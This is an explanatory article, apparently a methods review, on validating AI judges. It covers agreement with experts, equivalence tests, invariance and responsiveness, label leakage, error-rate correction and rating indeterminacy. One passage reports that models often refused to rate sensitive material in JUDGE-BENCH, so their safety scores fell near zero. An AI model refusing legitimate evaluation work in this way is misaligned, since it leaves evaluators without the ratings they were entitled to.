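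At least two experts should score each output, because the judge's agreement with an expert is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other. A kappa of 0.6 between the judge and an expert is disappointing if experts reach 0.9 with one another, but about as good as anyone could expect if they also reach 0.6.

Evaluators often compare an AI judge with the average of several experts. This can easily favour the judge, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores and so makes the average easier to match than a single expert. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On whether an answer met the requirements of its task, AI judges had a correlation of 0.519 with the average of three people but only 0.418 with individual people. Two people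 had a correlation of 0.474 with each other, so the judges appear better than people when compared with the average and worse when compared with individuals. For a fair test, the evaluator can set one person's scores aside, then compare both that person and the judge with the average of the remaining people.

The evaluator then decides how far to rely on the judge for each dimension. A clinic might let it score organisation unaided, have a physician check its flags for invented statements, and ask patients about tone. The judge needs to be more accurate where mistakes would do more harm. A sensitivity of 80% may be enough for detecting spelling errors but not invented allergies. The evaluator also needs to repeat the validation when the provider updates the judge, since the essay-marking audit found that new versions can be much stricter or more lenient.

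### Judges that match experts on some dimensions

In a study by Williams and colleagues, language models and clinicians answered questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six other clinicians and five AI judges then scored the roughly 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. An AI judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

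| | Criteria with equivalent scores | Overall strictness compared with clinicians | Increase in the odds of a higher score for each standard deviation of extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Similar, but too uncertain to count as equivalent | 2.57 times |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | More lenient | 1.11 times |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Much harsher | 1.20 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Much more lenient | 3.38 times |
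| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | More lenient | 1.98 times |
| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 times |

(The paper's discussion gives GPT-5 only one criterion.) Claude's overall strictness was closest to the clinicians', but this average combined criteria where it was too lenient with others where it was too harsh. An evaluator who validated only its overall score would have seen little sign of either problem.

No judge was equivalent on potential for demographic bias. Nearly all gave every answer a perfect score, although the clinicians saw possible bias in some. The judges did not fail in the same way on understanding of the local context, which seems closely related, so success on one criterion doesn't justify trusting a judge on the other.

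Combining judges helped only slightly. A panel with optimised weights was equivalent on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. A panel with equal weights was equivalent on only one. Changing the language also affected some judges more than others. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's scores moved 0.24 points further from the clinicians' scores, while Claude's moved only 0.05 further. A judge validated in English therefore needs another test before anyone uses it in Kinyarwanda.

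The equivalence test compares average scores, so a judge can pass while disagreeing with clinicians about individual answers. The average kappa between an AI judge and a clinician was 0.22, compared with 0.32 between clinicians. In other respects, the study may underrate AI judges. The equivalence margin of 0.2 points is narrow, the instructions included no Rwandan clinical guidelines or worked examples, and all five models date from 2025. The clinicians may also have favoured answers by other clinicians, since their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great for those answers as for AI answers. Those answers may have been better, but the judges are measured against the clinicians' scores, so any bias in those scores would count against a judge that didn't share it.

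Williams and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 HealthBench criteria the company examined. HealthBench's specific yes-or-no criteria are probably easier for a judge to apply than the Rwandan rubric's ratings of broad qualities such as alignment with medical consensus.

Judges also did well on specific checks in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study asked language models to find formulas that describe scientific data, and used AI judges for three properties:

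- Validity is whether a formula respects constraints that the researchers drew from scientific papers. The judge could run code to test this.
- Structure is how much of a hidden formula the answer recovered, on a scale with five levels.
- Memorisation is whether a model could write down the published formula before seeing any data.

Five experts labelled 135 items for each judge. The judges' agreement with the experts' majority verdict, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for validity, 0.84 for structure (with partial credit for near misses) and 0.77 for memorisation. All three were within the range of kappas between pairs of experts, although comparing the judges with a majority verdict somewhat favours them. With 135 items, a kappa of 0.82 also has a margin of error of about 0.1 if the two verdicts are equally common. Agreement is still very high, probably because the judges had written constraints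 or a known formula to check each answer against.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) presents JUDGE-BENCH, the largest comparison across properties. It tests 11 models on 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-rated items in total. The table below shows some of the results for GPT-4o. The last column estimates how well an individual person agrees with the combined human judgement, where the dataset allows it.

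| What the judge assessed | GPT-4o's agreement with people | An individual's agreement with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer follows instructions | 0.84 (kappa) | – |
| The same, on items designed to mislead | 0.58 (kappa) | – |
| Steps in solutions to maths problems | 0.82 (correlation) | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 (kappa) | 0.74 |
| Safety of medical answers | 0.01 (kappa) | – |
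| Safety of conversations | −0.24 (kappa) | 0.27 |

The figures for safety are low partly because models often refused to rate sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a rating, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable response with a random one. A score near zero may therefore reflect refusals more than poor judgement, and newer models may refuse less often. Another cause is that people agreed only weakly about the safety of conversations.

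No model was best on every property. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity, while two open models did best on coherence. All the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. They also agreed better with human raters when judging human writing than when judging machine-generated text. A judge validated on volunteers' ratings of human writing may therefore do worse as a substitute for physicians who assess AI notes.

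### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Validation needs expert labels even when several AI judges agree. AI judges, like human raters, can make the same mistakes, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are right. In the Rwandan study, AI judges agreed with one another more than clinicians did with each other (an average kappa of 0.53 against 0.32), but they agreed poorly with the clinicians.

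Mukherjee and colleagues compared all three kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges rated each answer. The table shows average correlations between individual raters.

| | Between judges | Between people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
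| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

The judges reached 88% of human agreement on task quality, which has requirements that a rater can verify. They reached only 58% on linguistic acceptability, even though they agreed with one another as much as people did.

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the difference by treating each rater's scores as an arrow. The correlation between two raters is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so the angle is 0° for perfect correlation and 90° for none. In the fair comparison with two other people's average, the judges were 4.3° further from people than another person was on task quality, and 11.0° further on linguistic acceptability. Averaging more judges moves the result toward the direction the judges share, which may not be the direction people share. Training judges on human ratings made them use more of the scale but barely changed the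 angle.

The correlations in the table show how little extra judges can help. If k judges have an average correlation of r_J with one another and r_P with a person, and their scores are equally spread out, the average of their scores has a correlation with that person of

r_P × √[k / (1 + (k − 1) × r_J)].

For linguistic acceptability, one AI judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.207 with a person's, and the average of five judges has a correlation of 0.30. Adding more similar judges can't raise this above 0.207 / √0.356 = 0.35. Another person's ratings have a correlation of 0.357, so one extra person would predict someone's rating slightly better than any number of similar judges. For task quality, the limit is 0.57, slightly above the 0.55 for the average of two people, so a large panel would be more useful there.

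Judges can make the same mistakes even when their designs are very different. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five judged 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, taken from benchmarks with human labels. Where a decision model called Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

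These errors are only differences from human labels, and some may come from conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. On six of the seven groups of items with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower average scores than people did. If the human raters had an unstated habit of reserving low scores for terrible work, every judge that followed the written scale would score lower than they did and be counted as wrong.

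Consulting another AI judge adds little accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepts a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a language model. Even with the best possible confidence thresholds, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. It can save money, because decision models are much cheaper than language models. But an evaluator who wants to catch the remaining errors should send some items to people, including items on which the judges agree.

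Poor agreement with people doesn't always prove that AI judges are wrong, because the people may disagree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three AI judges scored how comprehensively it handled each step of the legal test, using the Court's reasoning as a reference. The AI judges agreed with one another at 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, while the students reached only 0.09. Each AI judge's correlation with the students' average score was between 0.16 and 0.33.

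Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. The students' average is a weak standard, however. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most were near the top of the scale, which leaves little real variation to agree about. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three has a reliability of

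3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23.

Even a judge that knew the true quality exactly would then correlate with the students' average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. The correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 look less poor compared with 0.48, and we can't tell from the data whether the judges or the students were closer to the truth. But the judges and the students ranked the three versions of the model's instructions in the same order, so the judges may be adequate for that coarser comparison.

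### Invariance and responsiveness

Evaluators can also test a judge by changing something and seeing whether its verdict changes as it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use pairs of texts that differ by one small edit. If the edit leaves the property alone, the verdict should stay the same. If it changes the property, the verdict should change. This gives two measures:

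- *Invariance* is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- *Responsiveness* is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues call it construct sensitivity.

Chen and colleagues tested one property, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, a study might support the claim "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis." Moving "in adults with arthritis" to the front is harmless, but two other edits would turn the claim into an overclaim. Changing the phrase to "in adults" makes the claim cover more people, which they call a change of *scope*. Deleting "may" makes the claim more definite without changing whom it covers, which they call a change of *strength*.

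Whether an edit is harmless depends on the dimension being scored. Rewriting a clinical note in blunter language should not change its accuracy score but may lower its tone score. Deleting the word "not" should lower the accuracy score, even though the note looks almost the same. An evaluator therefore needs a separate set of edits for each dimension.

Chen and colleagues had three people, rather than an AI model, judge which edits change the meaning. With a model as the judge, the test might only show whether one model agrees with another. The three people labelled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept an edit only if most of the labels matched its intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the labellers' agreement was below 75%. That left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

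Judges with different cut-offs are hard to compare, because one that reacts to the slightest difference will be responsive but not invariant. The researchers therefore had each of seven judges give a graded score, and chose a cut-off at which the judge was invariant to at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, invariance was 0.945 and responsiveness 0.319, meaning that the judges rarely reacted to harmless edits but missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered.

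| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
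| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More or less formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Format changed | Harmless | 2.9% |

An average of invariance and responsiveness would hide this pattern. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both average 0.5, though neither is useful. High invariance doesn't guarantee responsiveness, so studies showing that a judge ignores formatting and word order don't show that it notices overclaims.

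The better choice between usable judges depends on the job. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an invariance of 0.917 and a responsiveness of 0.561, against 0.968 and 0.408 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If an editor used them at these rates on 1,000 edited claims, of which 50 had become overclaims, Claude would flag about 28 of the overclaims and 79 of the harmless edits, and Gemini would flag about 20 of the overclaims and 30 of the harmless edits. An editor with time to check every alert may prefer Claude, while one who can check only 50 may prefer Gemini. Ranking the judges by the simple average of their two scores would put Claude first in both situations.

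The judges were more responsive to scope (0.383) than to strength (0.262). The gap was 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189) and was in the same direction for all seven judges, although for one it was only 0.003. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the typical edit changed the length by about 5% in both groups. But scope and strength may not be the best way to group the edits. The judges noticed a removed condition, which counts as strength, more often than a wider population, which counts as scope, and another grouping fitted the results slightly better. Chen and colleagues also claim that telling a model to be accurate makes it narrow the scope of its claims while strengthening them, but they did not run that experiment.

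The finding that judges miss most of these edits is better supported than the contrast between scope and strength, but it comes from small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger judges may do better. The invariance of 0.945 is probably too high, because the researchers dropped both types of supposedly harmless edit that add length after people couldn't agree that they were harmless. Phrases meant as padding, such as "as is well known", added claims. The remaining edits don't test whether a judge prefers longer text, a clear weakness of several judges in the Rwandan study.

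### Labels that a judge can match without reading

High agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a judge works if a much simpler rule can match the same labels. If a researcher makes faulty notes by deleting sentences from good ones, the faulty notes will tend to be shorter, and a judge that prefers longer notes will appear to detect omissions. The researcher could remove this difference in length by also deleting unimportant sentences from the good notes.

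Chen and colleagues tested how much this problem affects public benchmarks where a judge chooses the better of two answers. They built a predictor that reads only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Benchmark | Labels the surface predictor matched |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
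| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| A dataset whose labels depend on how each answer was made | 99.6% |

On the last dataset, a judge could reach nearly perfect agreement without understanding any of the answers. The other benchmarks are much less prone to this problem, but a judge that matches 70% of MT-Bench's votes still beats the surface predictor by less than three points.

RewardBench tried to control for length by preventing the better answer from being the longer one. In the released set, the better answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so length is still a clue, and always picking the shorter answer is right about 60% of the time. RM-Bench has the least leakage, and it combines every pair of answers with three levels of style, so style alone is little help in telling which answer is better.

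Neither the MT-Bench result nor the votes for longer answers in *JudgeSense* show whether length swayed the voters or better answers tend to be longer. Either way, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's score alongside those of the surface predictor and people. If people agree with the labels 80% of the time and the surface predictor 67%, only the 13 points between them can show that a judge uses more than surface features.

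### Correcting for a judge's known errors

A judge with known weaknesses can still help to estimate how often a system fails. Suppose an AI judge flags 12% of 10,000 clinical notes as inaccurate. The correction for an imperfect human reference also works for an AI judge. Its general form is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If sensitivity is 0.70 and specificity is 0.95, the true rate is

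(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65 = 10.8%.

The corrected rate is close to the flagged rate because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The judge misses 323 of about 1,077 inaccurate notes and wrongly flags 446 accurate ones.

Real judges' error rates can be much more lopsided. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of required points. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so its sensitivity for missing points was 89.6% and its specificity 99.9%. If 45% of points were missing, it would report about 40%, and the formula would correct this to 45%.

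The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the example with clinical notes, a true specificity of 0.93 instead of 0.95 would lower the corrected rate from 10.8% to 7.9%, and a specificity of 0.97 would raise it to 13.4%. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within two points takes about 456 accurate notes. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge flagged only 4% of notes, the corrected rate would be −1.5%, which usually means that the specificity estimate is too low or the flagged rate is low by chance.

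*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. In its simplest form, experts and the judge both assess a random sample, and the judge also assesses a much larger set:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose experts find 46 inaccurate notes in a sample of 400 (11.5%). The judge flags 52 notes in the same sample (13%) and 12% of 10,000 other notes. The estimated rate of inaccurate notes is 12% + (11.5% − 13%) = 10.5%. This is lower than the experts' figure because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the other notes, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more inaccurate notes than usual.

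The estimate's 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of (expert − judge) / n],

where N is the size of the large set and n is the size of the sample, and a verdict counts as 1 for inaccurate and 0 for accurate. Because N is large, most of the uncertainty comes from disagreements between the judge and the experts. If the judge missed 14 of the 46 inaccurate notes and wrongly flagged 20 accurate ones, the margin is 2.9 points. The experts' labels alone would give 3.1 points, so 10,000 extra verdicts from this judge have added almost nothing. With a judge that missed two inaccurate notes and wrongly flagged four accurate ones, the margin would be about 1.4 points. To get the same margin without a judge, experts would have to label about 2,100 notes.

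The two methods give different results when a judge cannot detect a property, as was nearly the case with demographic bias for the judges in Rwanda. A judge that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. Prediction-powered inference returns the experts' rate for the sample, which is correct on average, but the judge does not improve it.

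Both methods fail if the expert labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a correction carries over any fault in the labelled sample, so if the labels reward length, the "corrected" rate will have the same bias. It is also unclear what rate to estimate when experts can reasonably give an item more than one rating.

Both methods also fail if the judge behaves differently outside the labelled sample. Suppose a hospital measures the judge's specificity as 0.95 on adult notes, but it is only 0.90 on children's notes. If sensitivity is still 0.70 and the judge flags 12% of the children's notes, the true rate there is 3.3%, while the formula with the adult figures gives 10.8%. Prediction-powered inference with the adult sample would be wrong in a similar way. The judge's error rate can also vary within a single rubric. In the science study, five of the 130 checklist entries accounted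 for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so an average correction would be far too small for those five.

The same problem can distort a comparison between products. Suppose two scribes each make errors in 10% of notes, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for the first but 0.90 for the second, perhaps because the second scribe's terse style leads to more false flags. With a sensitivity of 0.70 for both, the judge will flag 11.5% of the first scribe's notes and 16% of the second's. Correcting both rates with a specificity of 0.95 gives 10% and 16.9%, which widens the gap. The hospital needs a labelled sample from each scribe to avoid this.

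Neither method corrects individual verdicts, so a clinician who is about to sign a note still has to check it.

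## When more than one judgement is correct

Estimating how many notes are inaccurate requires assuming that each note is either accurate or inaccurate. Some properties don't always have a single correct rating. Two competent raters may disagree about whether a reply is friendly or an idea is original, and one rater may find both answers reasonable. An item is *indeterminate* if more than one rating is reasonable under the instructions. How evaluators ask about such items can change the reference judgement, and therefore which AI judge they select.

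### Four reasons why raters disagree

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) separates errors, such as slips of attention, from cases where raters do their best and still give different answers. Plank calls these cases variation because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. She cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

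Raters' judgements vary for several reasons. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes an ambiguous item, which lacks context that a rater needs, from a vague criterion, which defines the property poorly. Raters can also disagree on principle, and neither more context nor a better definition will resolve that disagreement.

Suppose raters must mark the comment "Get over here, you old goat" as offensive or not. They could disagree for any of these reasons.

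| Source of disagreement | How it arises here | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater presses the wrong key | Showing the rater the comment again |
| Ambiguous item | Some raters imagine a brother writing under a wedding photo, and others a stranger shouting at a pensioner | Saying who wrote it to whom |
| Vague criterion | Everyone knows that two friends are talking, but "offensive" could mean that the writer meant to hurt, that the friend felt hurt, or that a bystander would object | Defining "offensive" |
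| Principled difference | The definition is "demeans a group of people", and raters differ on whether a joke about age does so between friends | Possibly nothing |

Only carelessness is plain error. An evaluator can check for it by showing raters the same comment twice, but a rater who finds both answers reasonable may answer differently each time without making a mistake. The evaluator therefore has to ask whether the first answer was wrong or just wasn't the only reasonable one. Plank considers separating errors from real variation an open problem.

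It is also hard to tell whether raters disagree because a criterion is vague or because their principles differ. If the evaluator added the rule "jokes about age always count as offensive", agreement would rise, but some raters would be following a rule they think is mistaken. Higher agreement after the evaluator rewrites a criterion therefore doesn't prove that the raters had disagreed only about its wording.

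Agreement figures alone don't show which items are indeterminate. If 50 raters are sure a comment is offensive and 50 are sure it isn't, the vote is evenly split although nobody is in doubt. If all 100 find both answers reasonable but happen to choose "not offensive", the vote is unanimous.

### What a forced choice conceals

Most rating tasks require raters to choose one answer per item, which is called a *forced choice*. Raters can instead mark every answer they consider reasonable, which produces a *response set*. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when evaluators use forced choices to validate AI judges.

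Suppose 100 raters see the comment about the goat. Thirty accept only "offensive", 30 accept only "not offensive", and 40 accept either. If the 40 choose "offensive" with probability f when they have to pick, the number of votes for "offensive" is

30 + 40f.

Suppose 100 raters judge a comment. Thirty accept only "offensive", 30 accept only "not offensive", and 40 accept both. If each rater must pick one answer and the 40 choose "offensive" nine times in ten, it gets 66 votes. If they choose it one time in ten, it gets 34. The majority label flips although no rater has changed their opinion of the comment. A minor habit, such as giving people the benefit of the doubt, could cause the difference. With response sets, which record every answer a rater accepts, 70 raters accept "offensive" and 70 accept "not offensive" in both situations, because the 40 count towards each answer.

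Nobody can work back from the votes to the opinions. All three groups below give "offensive" 66 votes out of 100.

| Accept only "offensive" | Accept only "not offensive" | Accept either | How often these choose "offensive" | Total who accept "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 34 | 0 | – | 66 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 90% | 70 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 66% | 100 |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that evaluators can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that it tells raters what to do when several answers are reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many sets of opinions fit the same votes. To fully specify a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

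They also argue that response sets are the right standard for an AI judge, because the people who use its ratings can then decide how to treat doubtful items. A children's forum might remove any comment that a reasonable reader could find offensive, while a chat group for old friends might remove only comments with no innocent reading. If raters must choose a single answer, the treatment of doubtful items depends on the raters' habits instead.

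### How a forced choice can select the wrong judge

The distortion matters most when an AI judge handles uncertainty differently from the people it is meant to match. Suppose the 40 undecided people rarely choose "offensive", and an evaluator is choosing between two AI judges. The evaluator gets each judge's percentages by asking it the same question many times.

| | Only "offensive" | Only "not offensive" | Either | Chooses "offensive" if forced | Accepts "offensive" |
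|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 34% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Judge B | 34% | 66% | 0% | 34% | 34% |

Judge B matches the people's forced choices exactly, while Judge A gets the majority label wrong. But Judge A has the same response sets as the people, and Judge B never finds both answers reasonable. If a forum removes comments that at least half of raters could accept as offensive, Judge A will make the same decision as the people and Judge B won't. Recording the full split of votes instead of the majority label doesn't help, because Judge B matches the split too.

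Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing the acceptance rates directly, by adding up the squared differences for each answer. The people accept each answer 70% of the time. Judge A matches these rates, so its total is 0. Judge B accepts "offensive" 34% of the time and "not offensive" 66% of the time, so its total is 0.36² + 0.04² ≈ 0.13.

They tested the idea on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with commercial language models as judges. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The existing human data contained only forced choices, so they had to simulate people's response sets. They varied β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example, with "offensive" as the positive answer, β is 36 / 66 = 55% if the undecided raters rarely choose "offensive" and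 4 / 34 = 12% if they usually do. The AI judges' own values of β for the fluency of summaries varied about as much, from 10% to 53%.

In the published version, with nine models, judges selected by the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An earlier version, with eight models, details a similar case for toxicity. Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets but came seventh by forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first by forced choice, although its decisions about which outputs to block were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

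These are among the largest losses, and forced choice doesn't always mislead. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came first both ways. The results also depend on simulated opinions and assume that β is the same for every item in a task. The experiment shows how much harm a forced choice could do if people had certain habits. Measuring the actual harm would require asking people for response sets.

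An evaluator doesn't need to collect response sets for every item. In the simulations, 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate how raters resolve their doubts, and the resulting choice of judge was almost as good as with complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full distributions of votes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

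Σ h × log(h / j),

where h is the share of people who chose an answer and j is the judge's share. This becomes very large if a judge almost never gives an answer that many people chose. It worked nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 20% to 30%, whereas measures based on majority labels selected worse judges even at low values.

### Experts who apply different standards

Judging business ideas raises a different problem, because each expert may have a settled standard that colleagues don't share. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems generated from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in their field and used a written rubric with four or five levels for each dimension. The table shows their agreement in two of the three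 fields, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Dimension | Language technology (12 experts) | Materials chemistry (4 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Need for the product | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

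Of the six properties, only innovativeness had appreciable agreement in both fields, though it might seem the most subjective. Agreement was close to chance even on specificity, which is how clearly the reader can picture a concrete product.

The experts disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. The procedure may also have lowered the agreement figures, because experts scored the other dimensions only for ideas that were specific enough, which left fewer clearly bad ideas to agree about.

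Hirota and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is structured, partly because experts agree better on which ideas they score above their own median. They measure this agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of ideas that both experts scored above their median divided by the number that at least one did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Jaccard similarity and alpha aren't directly comparable. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33 but an alpha of about 0.

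The comparison of AI judges is better evidence. A judge given only the rubric agreed with experts hardly better than chance on many dimensions. The researchers then gave judges up to nine examples of human scores. An *aggregate* judge received examples from other experts, and a *personalised* judge received them from the expert whose score it had to predict. None of the examples came from the same patent as the idea being scored.

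The next table gives alpha for GPT-5 mini. For judges from the Qwen3 family, it gives the percentage of ideas in each expert's top half that the judge also put in its own top half. This would be about 50% by chance.

| Dimension | Alpha, aggregate | Alpha, personalised | Top-half overlap, aggregate | Top-half overlap, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 | 59% | 64% |
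| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 | 66% | 64% |
| Need for the product | 0.19 | 0.40 | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 | 49% | 67% |

A personalised judge could get a higher alpha just by learning how strict its expert is. The overlap between the judge's top half and the expert's is a useful check, because a strict expert's top half is as large as a lenient one's. On this measure, the personalised judges keep a clear lead on technical validity and market size, where experts evidently favour different ideas, but their lead on need for the product nearly disappears.

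On innovativeness, the aggregate judges did better than the personalised ones. This makes sense if experts largely share a standard for innovativeness, because other experts' scores are then good examples. Market size doesn't fit this explanation, since the language technology experts agreed on it more than on anything else, yet the personalised judges did much better. The tables give no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

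One idea was to adapt the screens of an electronic medical record system to each user's role. The expert and the personalised judge gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the aggregate judge gave it 4. The personalised and aggregate judges both described the idea as a plausible extension of existing technology, but they differed on how much credit that deserves.

A personalised judge also copies its expert's mistakes, so high agreement with one expert doesn't show that the expert is right. A company that can fund only one idea still has to decide whose standard to use. Personalised judges can at least show which experts are likely to support an idea, which a pooled score would hide.

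### Separating a model's errors from the task's ambiguity

When a model's label differs from the reference, the model may have made a mistake or the item may be indeterminate. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, developed a method to estimate how much of a model's error comes from each cause. It applies to ordered scales and has three steps:

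1. Two people who didn't help to create the reference label a small sample, with the same instructions as the model.
2. The evaluator sorts all differences from the reference into *boundary errors*, which are one level out, and *conceptual errors*, which are two or more levels out.
3. For each type, the evaluator compares the people's error rate, h, with the model's, m. The part of the model's error due to the task is m × h / (h + m), and the rest is due to the model.

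For example, if people make boundary errors on 20% of items and a model makes them on 30%, the task accounts for 12 percentage points of the model's error rate (0.30 × 0.20 / 0.50), and the model itself accounts for the other 18.

Xu and colleagues tried this on four tasks from education research, including rating the grammar of second-language learners. GPT-5 made far fewer model-specific errors than GPT-3.5, while the error due to the task changed by less than 1% on every task. They take this as evidence that better models can't remove a task's ambiguity.

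The formula would produce some of this stability whatever caused the errors. If a new model halves the boundary errors in the example to 15%, the part due to the task falls only from 12 to 8.6 points, while the part due to the model falls from 18 to 6.4. The formula also attributes half of a model's errors to the model when people make just as many, even if the model and people differ from the reference on the same items. Checking whether people and the model choose the same alternative label on the same items would test for ambiguity more directly.

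The human error rates are also uncertain because the main results use 20 items per task. If an annotator gets four wrong, the 95% interval for their error rate is about 8% to 42%. The method counts any carelessness by annotators as ambiguity and assumes the reference is right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't resolve doubts about whether a true label exists.

The distinction between boundary errors and conceptual errors may be more useful than the exact percentages. In one task, which asked how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, people made mostly boundary errors, and optimising the model's instructions with 200 labelled examples substantially improved its accuracy. In another, which involved classifying tutors' teaching moves, people made mostly conceptual errors, and better prompts made little difference. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples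 near the boundary for boundary errors and rewriting the definition for conceptual ones. Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, however, and the first used a three-level scale on which an error counts as conceptual only if it confuses the lowest level with the highest.

### Majority labels and their rivals

Researchers disagree about how to handle items that raters label differently. A majority label works well when a question has one answer, such as whether a picture contains a bird, and the disagreement comes from carelessness. If three raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of items, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. A single label is also convenient because many decisions are binary, such as whether to remove a comment from a forum.

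A majority vote of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a unanimous one. Adjudication and the Dawid–Skene method may combine ratings more accurately than a simple vote, but they are also designed to find one correct answer. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe how keeping only one label can permanently destroy information. A widely used dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and its creator put those of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. That is sensible for people picking mushrooms, but the dataset doesn't record which ones were unknown, so nobody can use it to test whether a classifier recognises doubtful cases.

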